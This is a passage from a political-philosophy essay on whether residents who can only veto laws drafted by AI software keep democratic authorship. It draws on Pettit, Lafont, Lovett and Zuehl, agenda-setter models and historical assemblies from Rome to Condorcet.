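The veto is also a poor substitute for the editorial powers on Pettit's list. The nurse who works nights cannot use it by herself, but a tribunal would hear a complaint from her alone, ask the town for its reasons, and perhaps order an exemption. So the residents would need courts, ombudsmen and an opposition as well as their veto to have even the editorial half of his theory.

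Pettit cites one scheme that does resemble Ben's position. In 1656 the English republican James Harrington proposed that a small senate debate and propose laws and a larger popular assembly accept or reject them without debate. Voters elected Harrington's senators for limited terms, however, so the people who could only accept or reject laws had chosen those who proposed them. Pettit also quotes the eighteenth-century English pamphleteer John Trenchard, who held that nations are free where magistrates act by rules that the people prescribe, and slaves where magistrates choose their own rules. Pettit takes this to describe editorial power, though prescribing rules to magistrates sounds much more like authorship. On Trenchard's terms, drafters who chose their own subjects and wrote their own texts would be choosing their own rules, even if the people occasionally rejected one.

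### The power to begin

The American philosopher James Bohman accepted Pettit's ideal of non-domination but thought that contestation was too weak to secure it. In *Democracy across Borders* (2007) he argued that a democracy must at least give its citizens the power to initiate deliberation. They must be able to raise issues, including how the democracy itself works, and have the others deal with them. People who can only contest are responding to an agenda that somebody else has set, however often they win. Bohman drew on Hannah Arendt, who connected freedom with the ability to begin something new.

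Pettit answers with the historian Oliver MacDonagh's account of how the Victorian British state came to regulate factories, emigrant ships and the treatment of children. Newspapers publicised an abuse, the public was outraged, and the government acted because it feared looking indifferent. On this account, electing reformers did not bring about the changes. This is good evidence that people can start legislation without a formal right to propose it, and many of the people in those factories and on those ships could not vote.

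This evidence is weaker for a legislature of AI systems, which have no reputation or seats to lose. Even if the systems did respond to outrage, relying on that would not meet Pettit's own standard, since he says a tenant is unfree even if the landlord always gives way.

Bohman's demand follows fairly directly from Pettit's idea of freedom, because Pettit cares about private masters as well as public ones. The tenant's landlord can evict her at will only because no statute stops him. If tenants cannot get such a statute proposed, they remain at his mercy, and no power to refuse other laws will help them. A defender of Pettit could reply that a government does not interfere with anyone by failing to pass a law, so a people without initiative is not dominated in that respect. This reply seems to overlook the landlord's power over the tenant. Pettit tries to meet Bohman's demand through elections.

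*Democratic Innovation Beyond Contestation* (Austrup 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from research on the influence of the rich. Wealthy people influence legislatures from outside, through lobbying, media ownership and donations, and are also heavily overrepresented among legislators. Recent reformers have mostly looked to the Roman tribunes and proposed new bodies through which ordinary citizens could block or investigate what elites do. Austrup thinks such bodies address only the outside influence. He would also reserve places on party lists for working-class candidates, so that different people write the bills. Austrup is concerned with who sits in parliament and Bohman with what any citizen can start, but on both accounts citizens who are excellent at contesting laws may still be presented with the wrong bills.

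### Deferring with one's eyes shut

In *Democracy without Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) objects to reforms that bypass public debate. Some theorists would give more decisions to experts, others would give them to small assemblies chosen by lot, and others would accept whatever a fair majority procedure produces. Lafont thinks each proposal asks citizens for blind deference, meaning that they must obey decisions without any way of judging or influencing whether they could accept them on reflection. A patient who follows her doctor's advice does not usually defer blindly, because she chose him, can ask him questions, and can go elsewhere. Citizens who must obey an assembly of strangers, whose reasons they have not heard, are in a worse position.

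Lafont's complaint has some force against Pettit's independent officials. Axtmann reports that Pettit calls them "indicative" representatives, meaning that if people choose them carefully and give them tight instructions, they will tend to decide as the people would with the same information. Lafont would ask how the people can know that the officials are doing so. Pettit can answer that the people can challenge any decision they doubt. The two are closer here than they seem, because Lafont also defends judicial review, arguing that one citizen with a constitutional complaint can oblige all the others to debate a law. She values contestation because it can start a discussion, whereas Pettit's contestation may end in a tribunal without one.

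Ben and Carla could avoid deferring blindly without endorsing every law. Everyone has to trust others, and a sensible person uses her own judgement to decide whom to trust, about what, and for how long. A town that had the software's drafts audited and refused a few of them each year might be deferring quite reasonably. The veto lets residents withdraw their trust from a particular law, but it does not give them an auditor, the drafters' reasons, or the power to dismiss the drafters. Without these, they would have little to go on except whether last year's laws had turned out badly.

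Lafont also responds to the argument, which supporters of AI drafting are sure to use, that ordinary people know too little to make laws. She points out that opponents of women's rights once cited women's ignorance of public affairs, which was partly the result of excluding them, as a reason to keep excluding them. One can accept the evidence that people are ignorant and still reject the recommendation to exclude them. The parallel also suggests that people who can only veto laws might slowly lose the ability to judge drafts because they never have to write any.

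She is less convincing when she claims that bypassing citizens' actual beliefs cannot even produce better results. It might well do so with water. If the software's rules kept the reservoir full and everyone obeyed them cheerfully for twenty years, her prediction would have failed in that town, but her other claim, that citizens must be able to see the laws as their own, would be unaffected.

### A people that only complains

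Axtmann makes the most hostile charge, that Pettit has removed the people from democratic theory as an actor that can transform society. He cites, among other evidence, the earlier writers Pettit draws on. Cicero called the poor of Rome dregs, Harrington thought debate among the people led to anarchy, and the American *Federalist* papers praised "the total exclusion of the people, in their collective capacity" from government. Pettit himself wants officials to hear complaints away from the noise of popular discussion, and he thinks democracy is too important to leave to politicians. Axtmann contrasts this with the crowds who occupied squares in Cairo, Madrid, Athens and New York from 2011 and demanded to govern themselves.

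Drawing on Harrington and the Romans doesn't make Pettit wrong. He can use a device from Harrington without sharing Harrington's opinion of the poor, and he extends to everybody a protection that Romans kept for citizens. He could add that the people in his account are always active, filing complaints, joining campaigns and marching, though they do so as individuals and groups. In his article on sovereignty, Pettit argues that a constitution that shares power roughly equally among individual citizens thereby makes the people as a body sovereign.

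Axtmann is more persuasive about large changes. No country has founded a national health service through appeals to an ombudsman. Pettit leaves such changes to elections, so the charge only partly applies to him, but it applies fully to a people with only a veto. Axtmann also points out that educated and well-off people take part in politics far more than others, so an equal right to complain may in practice be a right for people with time and lawyers. Likewise, if citizens had thirty days to object to a draft law, shift workers in the flats uphill would probably send in fewer objections than people in the houses with gardens.

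### Those who live with the law

In *The Authorship Principle* (2026), Reiter bases his defence of authorship on who bears a law's consequences. He defines democracy as the shared capacity of people who live under laws to take part in making them. He regards elected representation as a form of heteronomy because it separates citizens from the power to make law. He also argues that people whom a law does not affect must not exercise binding authority over it.

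The exclusion rule conflicts with Pettit's view that nobody should judge his own case, which is why he would have commissioners with nothing to gain draw electoral boundaries. Reiter wants the people with something to lose to decide. Both concerns apply to the watering ban. Gardeners with an interest in the hours are poor judges of what is fair to everybody else, and a consultant who lives in another county may not care enough to get the hours right. Rousseau addressed both concerns by having an outsider draft the laws and the people who would live under them vote.

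AI systems do not water gardens or pay fines, so under Reiter's rule they cannot hold binding authority over the ban. But it is not obvious that a drafter facing a veto holds such authority. Ben and his neighbours make the draft law by voting yes, whereas if Carla stays silent, it takes force on the systems' authority. So Reiter's rule, read strictly, might permit Ben's arrangement and forbid Carla's. The principle of authorship would rule out both, because neither Ben nor Carla takes part in making the law.

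The exclusion rule also requires deciding whom a law affects, which is often what people disagree about. A resident who has no garden still drinks from the reservoir, and a taxpayer is affected by almost everything. A wide definition would exclude hardly any citizen, while under a narrow one the 600 gardeners could claim that watering hours are nobody else's business. Whoever decided whom the law affects would already be exercising authority over it.

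### Whether a large electorate authors anything

All these replies assume that citizens of a democracy can author its laws. Many political scientists and philosophers doubt that they can, and if the doubters are right, a people with only a veto may have less reason to envy democratic citizens.

The American political scientist William Riker gave one version of the doubt in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), arguing that no election reveals what the people want, because fair methods of counting can produce different winners from the same opinions. Suppose 400 residents prefer the ban, then the charge on heavy users, then doing nothing. Another 350 prefer doing nothing, then the charge, then the ban, and the last 250 prefer the charge, then doing nothing, then the ban. If the option with the most first choices wins, the town gets the ban. If the top two options go to a run-off, doing nothing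 beats the ban by 600 to 400. If the town compares the options in pairs, the charge beats both of the others.

Riker added that clever politicians exploit this by controlling the agenda. He concluded that the only thing voting can reliably do is let people remove rulers they dislike. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), the political theorist Gerry Mackie re-examined Riker's historical cases and argued that such paradoxes are rare in real politics. Riker's argument also raises a difficulty for his own conclusion. If the counting method can decide who wins, it can also decide who is removed, so a removal may tell us as little about the will of the people as a law does.

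Pettit partly shares this doubt, writing that a large electorate cannot meet the conditions for being a collective agent. This is one reason he does not base democracy on a collective will. He later held that the people as a body can be sovereign, which presumably requires a constitution to organise them.

The American philosopher Niko Kolodny argues in *Rule Over None* (2014) that people must control a part of their lives to be autonomous in it, and that one vote among millions gives them no control. The resident who could decide the town's vote one time in forty would do so about once in 1,250 times among a million evenly divided voters, and practically never if opinion leaned even slightly one way. Kolodny thinks democracy matters instead because unequal political power creates a social hierarchy something like a caste system, which equal votes help to prevent.

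### Authors together

In *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy* (2022), Lovett and Zuehl accept that no citizen controls the state but deny that authorship requires such control. When you vote for a candidate who wins, your vote is one of the causes of her victory even if she would have won without you. People can also author something together, as a jazz quartet makes a song beautiful although no player controls how it sounds.

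Lovett and Zuehl explain joint authorship by adapting an account by the American philosopher Michael Bratman. Two residents of a house jointly intend to paint it blue when each aims that they paint it blue together, each plans to do part of the work and their plans fit, and each will do her part only if she expects the other to do hers. If the house ends up blue because of these attitudes, they jointly author that result. Lovett and Zuehl think that citizens can have joint intentions about their laws, and that acting on them is valuable in much the same way as choosing one's own career. This avoids treating the people as one large person, whose freedom might not benefit the individuals in it.

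Lovett and Zuehl support the claim by imagining a society that replaces its legislature with an algorithm, created by a reliable deity to produce just laws. The case is much like Forst's perfect machine. They concede that an unjust society would have strong reasons to do this, but think it would still lose something of value. Kolodny cannot easily explain this loss, since under the algorithm everybody is equally powerless and no caste arises. Those who think that democracy merely protects people from coercion have the same trouble if, as Lovett and Zuehl believe, only agents can coerce and an algorithm is not an agent. Lovett and Zuehl conclude that people have lost the good of governing themselves. Kolodny accepts a parallel implication of his view for old constitutions that bind the living, to which he sees only practical objections. The argument will not persuade readers who think that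 the society loses nothing by adopting the algorithm.

Their account has implications for Ben. Suppose a decorator suggests blue, and both residents agree and set to work. It would be odd to deny that they have jointly decided on the colour. Likewise, if 600 residents vote for the ban, each intending that the town adopt it and counting on the others to comply, they seem to be joint authors at least of the town's having the ban.

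Lovett and Zuehl add several conditions that weaken this. To author an outcome, a person's aims must cause it and not merely match it, so approval is not enough. If a third party always arranged the world to suit your joint intentions, you might still not count as its author, and software that drafted laws by predicting the town's wishes would be such a third party. Authors also need several decent options that differ from one another, whereas Ben has a single text and an empty reservoir. Finally, a group has an option only if its members can coordinate on it. The labourers who built the pyramids could not together have chosen to build something else, since anybody who started to organise them would have been executed. Carla faces no such threat, but if 501 residents have no practical way to find one another within thirty days, then on this account they never had the option of refusing the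 ban.

It is less clear how far actual democracies meet these conditions. People who vote for opposite parties do not seem to intend the same thing together, and Lovett and Zuehl accept that deep disagreement reduces joint authorship. They also drop Bratman's usual requirement that members know of one another's intentions, because they consider it too demanding for large groups. Lovett (2020) argues further that if voters are as ignorant, irrational and easily led as much research suggests, they do not get this part of democracy's value. If so, joint authorship is possible in a large state, but most citizens do not have it.

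### If nobody writes the laws now

If Riker and Kolodny are right and no electorate has ever written a law, people might seem to lose nothing by having only a veto, since they never had the authorship they would be giving up.

Riker's position does not support this, because he thought that voters could at least remove their rulers, and people with only a veto cannot. However many drafts they refuse, the same systems will write the next one. Even by Riker's standard, the most modest in the debate, they are worse off than the citizens of an ordinary democracy unless they can also vote to replace the drafters.

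Kolodny's argument about the single voter counts against the veto as much as against authorship. One refusal among a million voters controls no more than one vote does, so if the argument shows that citizens lack authorship, it also shows that they lack editorial control in Carla's sense. That leaves equality as the basis for comparing the two. A veto-only people might do quite well by that measure, since parliaments overrepresent the rich and the software might not. But Gregory's worry about the programmers applies here too, since they would have a power that nobody else had, and Kolodny would have every reason to object to that.

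The loss might still be small for some citizens. Lafont cites research by the political scientists Benjamin Page and Martin Gilens, who found that most Americans' opinions have remarkably little influence on policy, and that people get what they want mainly when the wealthy want it too. Someone with so little influence might even gain by trading it for a real veto. But this is an argument about how badly some democracies work, and Lafont uses the same findings to argue for giving citizens more influence.

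One vote in a million counts for almost nothing, but a single person can make a visible difference at the earlier steps of lawmaking. One hydrologist can put a river on the national agenda, and one resident can think of the exemption for vegetable plots that everybody else then adopts. Most people never do this, and in a country of millions only a few can get a hearing. But a veto-only role takes these steps away and leaves people only the vote. They could still write an article that persuades thousands of others to refuse a bad draft, but an article calling for a missing law would get it proposed only if the drafters happened to take it up.

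## What a proposer can get past people who can only refuse

People with only a veto can stop a law that most of them dislike, but a proposer who knows what they will put up with can write a law just good enough to pass. Political economists have worked out how far such a law can be from what people want, which depends mostly on what happens if they refuse it.

### Take it or leave it

Economists used to assume that majority voting gives the middle voter what she wants. If residents are ranked by how much they would spend on schools, any budget far from the middle resident's preference loses to a closer one, but only if somebody is free to propose the closer one. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal 1978) models a vote in which only one person, the agenda-setter, can make a proposal. He puts a single budget to the vote, and if it fails,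 a fallback budget, called the reversion, takes effect. He wants the largest budget he can get, though not necessarily out of greed. He might be a school superintendent who believes the schools need the money.

The town's water rules range from 0, where everybody may water whenever they like, to 100, where nobody may water a garden at all. The middle resident wants 50 and judges every rule by its distance from 50. The software aims for 100, because its designers told it to keep the reservoir as full as possible. If the rule in force is 40 and a refusal leaves it in place, she will accept anything from 40 to 60. The software proposes 60, and she votes yes along with everyone who wants a stricter rule than she does, which makes a majority.

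If the reversion is 10, the middle resident will accept 90, and if it is 0, she will accept 100. For any reversion *r* below 50, the proposer gets 100 − *r*, so the worse the reversion is for the residents, the more the proposer can get. The middle resident gains nothing from any of these laws. For example, a rule of 90 is 40 points too strict for her, which is as far from what she wants as the old rule of 10 was.

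Suppose instead that the reversion is 60. Most residents would vote for 50, but they cannot propose it and the software has no reason to. The software cannot get more than 60 either, because the middle resident would refuse, so the rule stays at 60. Swiss citizens can put their own text to a vote if they collect enough signatures, and residents with that right could move the town to 50.

The veto guarantees that the middle resident never gets a rule she likes less than the reversion. This protects her well if she likes the reversion. If it is already at 50, the rule she prefers, no stricter rule can pass. But the veto does not guarantee her any share of an improvement. A town that starts at 0 could move 50 points closer to what she wants, yet it ends up just as far away on the other side. How well she does above that minimum depends on the proposer's aims. If the software aimed for 55, a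 reversion of 10 would lead to 55, and the residents might credit their veto for a result that came from the designers' choice of aim.

Romer and Rosenthal concluded that most voters may be better off if the agenda-setter can impose some taxes without asking them, a result they called seemingly perverse. On the water scale, if the software may impose any rule up to 40 by itself, refusing a stricter rule leaves the residents with 40, and they end up with 60. If it needs their approval for every restriction, refusal leaves them with unlimited watering, and they end up with 100, a worse law for them even though they can veto more.

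They also imagined a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The department would demolish the old bridge in any case, so by the usual cost-benefit reasoning its condition should not affect the new one's size. In their model, the worse the old bridge, the more expensive the new one that voters approve. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters approve one so expensive that every one of them would have preferred something cheaper.

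The same reasoning makes expiry dates risky. People who cannot propose repeals might reasonably ask that every law lapse after five years unless they renew it. In 1976 the United States Congress was considering a bill to cut waste by reviewing federal programmes from zero every five years. Romer and Rosenthal warned that this could strengthen the agencies, since few members would let a programme they valued drop to nothing. If the town's rule of 60 expired and the reversion became 0, the software could replace it with 100. An expiry date would help more if the town went back to the previous rule and the residents had liked that rule.

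A proposer can also gain by keeping a subject off the ballot. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote in 1960 that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power," and Robert Dahl later held that in a democracy the people alone must decide how matters reach the agenda. In *Agenda Democracy*, Carpenter (2022) complains that research on agendas has since lost touch with democratic theory. He cites campaigners against slavery in Britain and the United States, who petitioned legislatures to take up a subject that many people assumed legislatures could not or should not touch.

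### School budgets in Oregon

If voters get what the middle voter wants, the reversion should not affect how much they spend, but if an agenda-setter exploits them, places with a lower reversion should spend more. Oregon's school districts were a good place to test this. A district needed voters' approval only to levy more than a certain amount. That amount depended on what the district had spent in 1916, raised by 6 per cent a year, so by 1971 it was about 25 times the original figure. Districts that had spent little or nothing in 1916 therefore had a very low reversion half a century later, for reasons that had little to do with what their residents wanted by then.

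Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that held budget votes in 1971. They estimated what a typical household in each district would want to spend, given its income, its share of the school tax and the number of pupils. They then tested whether the reversion explained the remaining differences. They modelled the proposals and results of the first three votes together because a school board that lost could try again, up to a legal limit.

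Their results supported the model. Those results and earlier estimates by two of them and a colleague indicate that agenda control matters, and that the threat was strongest where the reversion was too low to keep the schools open. In some districts the voters did refuse, and the schools closed for several months. This was rare, as the model predicts, but it showed other voters that the threat was real.

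Voters also underestimated how much money their schools received from the state, and this raised spending considerably. They thought a refusal would leave the schools poorer than it would, so they accepted more spending than they needed to. A proposer therefore gains when the outcome of refusal looks worse than it is, and may also be the one describing that outcome to the voters.

The study also shows that agenda-setters had less control than the simple model predicts. An agenda-setter who knew exactly what voters would accept would win every vote narrowly. But 42 of the 111 districts lost their first vote. Of these, 25 passed a budget on the second attempt, 13 on the third and 4 on the fourth. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal 1979) had already extended the model to uncertain turnout and repeated votes. In that version, the agenda-setter first proposes a high budget, hoping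 his supporters will turn out, and lowers it a little after each defeat. The Oregon study found no sign that school boards learned about the voters from the votes they lost. Oregon's voters may have been protected partly because school boards didn't know which budgets would pass. An agenda-setter with software that could predict each household's vote from its records might come closer to the well-informed one in the model than any school board did.

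All this evidence comes from the model's inventors, who compared districts statistically. A later change in the law allowed a better test. From 1987 to 1990, Oregon gave its districts a "safety net," under which a failed vote left them with at least the previous year's budget in cash terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) used this change to re-examine the theory in *The twilight of the setter*, and found that voters became much harder to frighten into approving large budgets. Voters had the same power to refuse as before 1987, but refusing had become less dangerous.

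But proposers do not always behave as the model assumes. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (1992), an analysis of 544 school districts in New York State, found that large districts behaved more as if they wanted the biggest possible budget, while small districts' proposals were closer to what the middle voter wanted. Perhaps superintendents in small districts ask for less because they meet the voters in daily life, though there could be other explanations. If that is the reason, it would not apply to software that makes proposals.

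### How three voters end up with what none of them wants

The options on water can be placed on a single scale, but most lawmaking involves several issues at once. Majority preferences can then form a cycle, as they did among the town's three groups over the ban, the charge and doing nothing. In 1976 the American political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that, under fairly weak conditions, a proposer can use such cycles to lead majorities from any policy to any other by putting the right options to the vote in the right order.

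The standard example has three voters, a proposer and four policies called *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*. They rank the policies like this, from best to worst:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | *z* | *w* | *x* | *y* |
| Voter 2 | *x* | *y* | *z* | *w* |
| Voter 3 | *y* | *z* | *w* | *x* |
| Proposer | *w* | *x* | *y* | *z* |

The policy in force is *z*, which the proposer likes least. All three voters prefer *z* to *w*, the proposer's favourite, so he would lose by three votes to none if he proposed *w* straight away in a single vote.

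So he first proposes *y*, which beats *z* with the votes of 2 and 3. Then he proposes *x*, which beats *y* with the votes of 1 and 2. Finally he proposes *w*, which beats *x* with the votes of 1 and 3, so three majority votes have moved the group from *z* to *w*.

McKelvey's voters choose the better of the two policies in front of them and ignore what comes next. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that voters who think ahead can limit a proposer who must announce the whole sequence in advance. In this example he can then get only *x*. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* objected that this literature considers only one type of agenda, and that other types allowed by ordinary parliamentary practice have more influence even when people vote strategically.

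Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, changed a different assumption. Their proposer announces nothing in advance and chooses each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote. The policy that wins the third and final round takes effect. The voters know everyone's rankings and look ahead to the final outcome, but they still end up with *w*, as McKelvey's voters do.

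The explanation starts with the last round. No vote follows it, so the voters compare the proposal only with the policy in force. If that policy is *z*, the best the proposer can get is *y*. If it is *y*, he can get *x*, and if it is *x*, he can get *w*. The voters know this in the first two rounds, so they compare the final results of saying yes and saying no. The table shows where the group ends up from each starting point.

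| Policy in force | One round left | Two rounds left | Three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| *z* | *y* | *x* | *w* |
| *y* | *x* | *w* | *w* |
| *x* | *w* | *w* | *w* |
| *w* | *w* | *w* | *w* |

In the first round, the proposer offers *y*. If it passes, *y* will be in force with two rounds left, and the group will end up with *w*. If it fails, *z* will be in force instead, and the group will end up with *x*. The voters are therefore choosing between *w* and *x*, and voters 1 and 3 prefer *w*. So voter 1 votes for *y* over *z*, even though he likes *y* least and *z* best.

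In the second round, the proposer offers *x*. If it passes, the last round will end in *w*, and if it fails, in *x*. Voters 1 and 3 again vote yes, although voter 3 is giving up her favourite for the policy she likes least. In the third round they choose *w* over *x*. Both have now approved every step without making a mistake.

All three voters would have been better off refusing everything, but a pact to do so would break down at the last vote. If they refused twice, *z* would still be in force in the last round, and the proposer would offer *y*. Voters 2 and 3 would accept it because they prefer it to *z*. Voter 1 knows this, so he does the best he can without a pact. Ali and colleagues leave open how far voters could protect themselves by forming voting blocs.

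### When the trick works

Ali and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, the proposer gets his favourite policy from any starting point if and only if the situation is "manipulable". This means that for every policy except his favourite, there is another that both he and a majority prefer to it. When this condition holds and there are four policies, three rounds are always enough.

The water scale is not manipulable. If the rule is 90, no majority wants a stricter one, so with a reversion of 10 the proposer gets 90 in the first vote and nothing more in later rounds. But with three or more issues, nearly every pattern of preferences is manipulable, even if the voters largely agree and the current policy already suits them. Software that could not get past 60 on water could therefore do better by putting water, parking and school meals in one package. Requiring each law to deal with a single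 subject would presumably make this harder.

The proposer's task is easier still if a law can move money between people, because he can always take from one of them and give a little to everybody else, who will vote for it. Next time he takes from someone else. Ali and colleagues show that three rounds are enough for him to get his favourite division under any rule that requires no more than a two-thirds majority.

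This cannot happen to a single person who holds a veto and has consistent preferences, because that person would never accept anything they liked less than *z*. If only voter 1 could refuse, the policy would stay at *z*. If only voter 2 could refuse, the group would get her favourite, *x*, and if only voter 3 could, it would get that voter's favourite, *y*. The three end up with *w* because they hold the veto jointly, and majority choices can be inconsistent over time even when each voter's preferences are consistent. If each of the three had a separate veto, as each person does in Forst's theory, the policy would also stay at *z*. But a separate veto would not help a person whose reversion is bad. One resident deciding alone would still accept 90 if the alternative were 10.

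The proposer also needs a deadline. Other economists have studied negotiations that have no deadline and end only when the voters reject a proposal or the proposer stops making them. There he moves the group from *z* to *y* and no further. Voters 2 and 3 refuse *x* because they know that if they accepted it, he would come back with *w*, which both of them like less than *y*. With a deadline, refusing *x* leads to *x* anyway, because the proposer can make one final offer that they will accept.

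An annual budget has a natural deadline, since nobody can go on negotiating it once the year is over. A rule about garden hoses has none, so an AI legislature might have more power over budgets than over standing laws. A proposer may also benefit from creating a deadline. Ali and colleagues suggest that he could create a crisis, or tie his proposal to something that cannot wait, such as raising a government's debt limit.

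Letting the residents make some of the proposals might not solve the problem. *Democratic Policy Making with Real-Time Agenda Setting* (Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo, 2002) studies groups whose members take turns proposing, with each new law replacing the last. When the group is dividing benefits and costs, and enough members have had a turn, the last proposer effectively dictates the result, and everyone else can end up worse off than if the group had done nothing. If a town let residents submit proposals all spring but let the software make the final one in June, the residents might gain very little.

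These results are theorems about voters who know one another's preferences and reason perfectly. Nobody has shown that a thousand residents would behave like the three voters, and real majorities may cycle less often than the theory allows, as Mackie argued against Riker. But thinking ahead does not protect the voters in these theorems, and residents who are confused or in a hurry would not necessarily do better.

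### Forty minutes a law

In all these models, everybody knows what each proposal contains and voting takes no time or effort. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 laws a year, each 20 pages long, and a resident reads a page in two minutes. Reading them all would take her 40,000 minutes, or about 667 hours, which is nearly 17 working weeks of 40 hours. She would need more time to find out what the old rules were and to talk to anyone about the new ones.

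The residents could share the work. If each of the 1,000 read ten laws, each would spend less than seven hours, and every law would have ten readers. But if the town blocks a law only when 501 residents refuse it, those ten would have thirty days to persuade at least 491 others who had not read it. They could use software to summarise the laws, but then they would be relying on whoever supplied the summaries.

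Any one resident also has little reason to make the effort. If opinion is evenly divided, her vote decides the result about one time in forty, so she would have to read forty laws, which takes nearly 27 hours, for each one her vote decided. Most laws are not so evenly balanced, so she would usually have to read more.

The effort of taking part makes laws easier to pass under the objection rule and harder to pass under the approval rule. Suppose that reading a law and voting on it bothers each resident as much as a rule 10 points further from what she wants. Under the objection rule, she will refuse a law only if it is more than 10 points worse for her than the reversion. Under the approval rule, she will vote for one only if it is at least 10 points better. Romer and Rosenthal's model leaves out this effort, but it is easy to add to the water scale, where the middle resident still wants 50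 and the software's target is still 100.

| Reversion | Result if taking part is free | Objection rule with a cost of 10 | Approval rule with a cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| 10 | 90 | 100 | 80 |
| 40 | 60 | 70 | 50 |
| 50 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| 60 | 60 | 70 | 60 |

Under the objection rule, the residents lose the veto's only guarantee, that they won't end up with a law they like less than the current one. A town that has exactly the rule it wants, 50, gets 60, because a change of 10 points isn't worth fighting. The next year 60 is the reversion, and the software can propose 70. If the residents judge each step by itself, the town goes from 50 to 100 in five years without anyone objecting. Under the approval rule the town stays at 50, since nobody will make an effort to pass a law they like less.

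The approval rule also has a drawback. If the reversion is 45, the middle resident would prefer a law that moved it to 50, but she would not bother to vote for a gain of only 5 points. With a thousand laws a year, many small improvements would fail. The protection also depends on what people do with laws they haven't read. If residents tire of ballots and tick yes out of habit, the town learns no more from their votes than from Carla's silence.

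The rules also give drafters different incentives to write clearly. Under an approval rule, a law fails if nobody takes the trouble to approve it, so its drafters have some reason to keep it short and explain it. Under an objection rule, a law passes if nobody objects, so its drafters gain if it is long, dull and published on the same day as many others.

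## Assemblies and electorates limited to yes or no

For more than two thousand years, states have set up assemblies and electorates that could accept or refuse laws but not write them. Some of these bodies hardly ever refused a law, but Swiss voters have rejected about two in five of the laws that opponents brought to a vote. Since 1891 Swiss voters have also been able to propose changes to their constitution, which makes Switzerland the best place to compare the power to refuse with the power to propose.

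### Rome: one question, many proposers

In the Roman Republic only an official, such as a consul, a praetor or one of the ten tribunes of the plebs, could put a bill to the people. He asked the citizens whether they wanted the bill, and each voted either "as you ask" or to leave things as they were. Citizens voted in groups, such as the thirty-five tribes, and a majority of the groups decided. Nobody could amend the text, and at the public meetings before the vote citizens spoke only if the presiding official called on them.

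Rousseau was impressed by how often the Roman assemblies met, but ancient writers mention hundreds of bills and only a handful of defeats. Voters may have done as they were told, officials may have dropped bills that proved unpopular at the public meetings, or historians may seldom have recorded failures. Too little evidence survives to decide between these explanations. Voting took place only in Rome, so most citizens lived too far away to take part.

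A refusal was not always final. Livy reports that in 200 BC almost all the groups refused to declare war on Philip V of Macedon, because they were tired from the long war with Hannibal. The consul called the citizens together, warned them that Philip would otherwise bring the war to Italy, and won a second vote.

The Romans also made rules against unfair tactics in lawmaking. A law of 98 BC required an interval of three market days between publishing a bill and voting on it, and forbade officials to combine unrelated measures in a single bill.

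Roman voters had one advantage over Ben and Carla because their proposers competed. In 133 BC the tribune Tiberius Gracchus took a bill on public land straight to the assembly, over the objections of most senators. Popular anger could also put a subject up for legislation. Carpenter retells Livy's story of a debtor whose visible mistreatment caused such an outcry that the Senate met, and a law against imprisonment for debt followed. Politicians who needed votes for their next office had some reason to take up such grievances.

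### Bonaparte's silent chamber and his plebiscites

Napoleon Bonaparte's constitution of December 1799 gave the two legislative chambers narrow roles in lawmaking. Only the government could propose a law. A Tribunate of 100 members debated the bill and took a position for or against it. A Legislative Body of 300 then heard speakers from the Tribunate and the government and voted by secret ballot without debate. Neither chamber could amend a bill, but the government could withdraw one at any point and bring it back in a different form.

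In December 1801 the Legislative Body narrowly rejected the opening part of Bonaparte's civil code, and the Tribunate opposed the next part. Bonaparte withdrew his bills, which left the members with nothing to vote on. A fifth of them had to leave in 1802, and because the constitution did not say how to choose them, he let the Senate do it. The senators removed his most prominent critics, and the code then passed with little trouble. Bonaparte later halved the Tribunate and abolished it in 1807. The members had a real veto, but Bonaparte could influence who kept a seat.

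He also put questions to the whole electorate. The constitution took force on 25 December 1799, while people were still voting on it, so refusing it would have meant removing a government already in power. The official result was 3,011,007 in favour and 1,562 against. The historian Claude Langlois later found that the interior ministry, which Bonaparte's brother Lucien ran, had roughly doubled the number of yes votes. According to *Plebiscites, Referendums, and Ballot Initiatives as Institutions of Popular Sovereignty* (2022), when Bonaparte asked voters to extend his term beyond the constitutional limit, they signed their names in the yes or the no column of a register, where others could read them. Bonaparte had rewritten the question his Council of State recommended.

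Labud, Koelewijn and colleagues (2026) report a recent parallel in *The World of Referendums*. In September 2025 Guinea's military rulers held a vote on a constitution that allowed them to stay in power. They restricted the media, opposition groups boycotted the vote, and the official count was 89 per cent in favour.

But a government can lose a vote it has called. Two months later Ecuador's government asked voters four questions, including whether to allow foreign military bases again, and they said no to all four. Opponents could campaign, people voted in secret, and a refusal left the existing constitution in place. Without these conditions, a large yes vote is poor evidence of what people think.

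### Condorcet's plan to let citizens start a review

In 1793 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out a procedure for the people to call a vote themselves. He named it the "censure of the people" and included it in a draft constitution for France.

A citizen who wanted to reform a law or add a new one had to collect fifty signatures, which showed only that the request deserved discussion. His local assembly had to meet the following Sunday to discuss it. If the assembly supported him, the request went to the other assemblies in the district, then to those in the region, and finally to the national assembly. If the national assembly refused to consider it, every local assembly in the republic voted on the same question. If they sided with the citizen, the national assembly had lost the nation's trust and the voters had to replace it. The voters could challenge the new assembly's decision in the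 same way.

Representatives would still have written most laws under this plan, but they could not have ignored a subject for long without risking their seats. *Plebiscites, Referendums, and Ballot Initiatives as Institutions of Popular Sovereignty* argues that Condorcet offered the most convincing way to turn Rousseau's theory into institutions, although Rousseau was willing to let Geneva's magistrates filter new laws.

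Nobody knows how the plan would have worked. Condorcet's allies fell from power that summer, and the Jacobins instead adopted a constitution under which a bill would become law unless, within forty days, a tenth of the local assemblies in more than half of the departments objected. The Jacobins postponed that constitution until the end of the war, and it never took force.

### Switzerland: a hundred days to object

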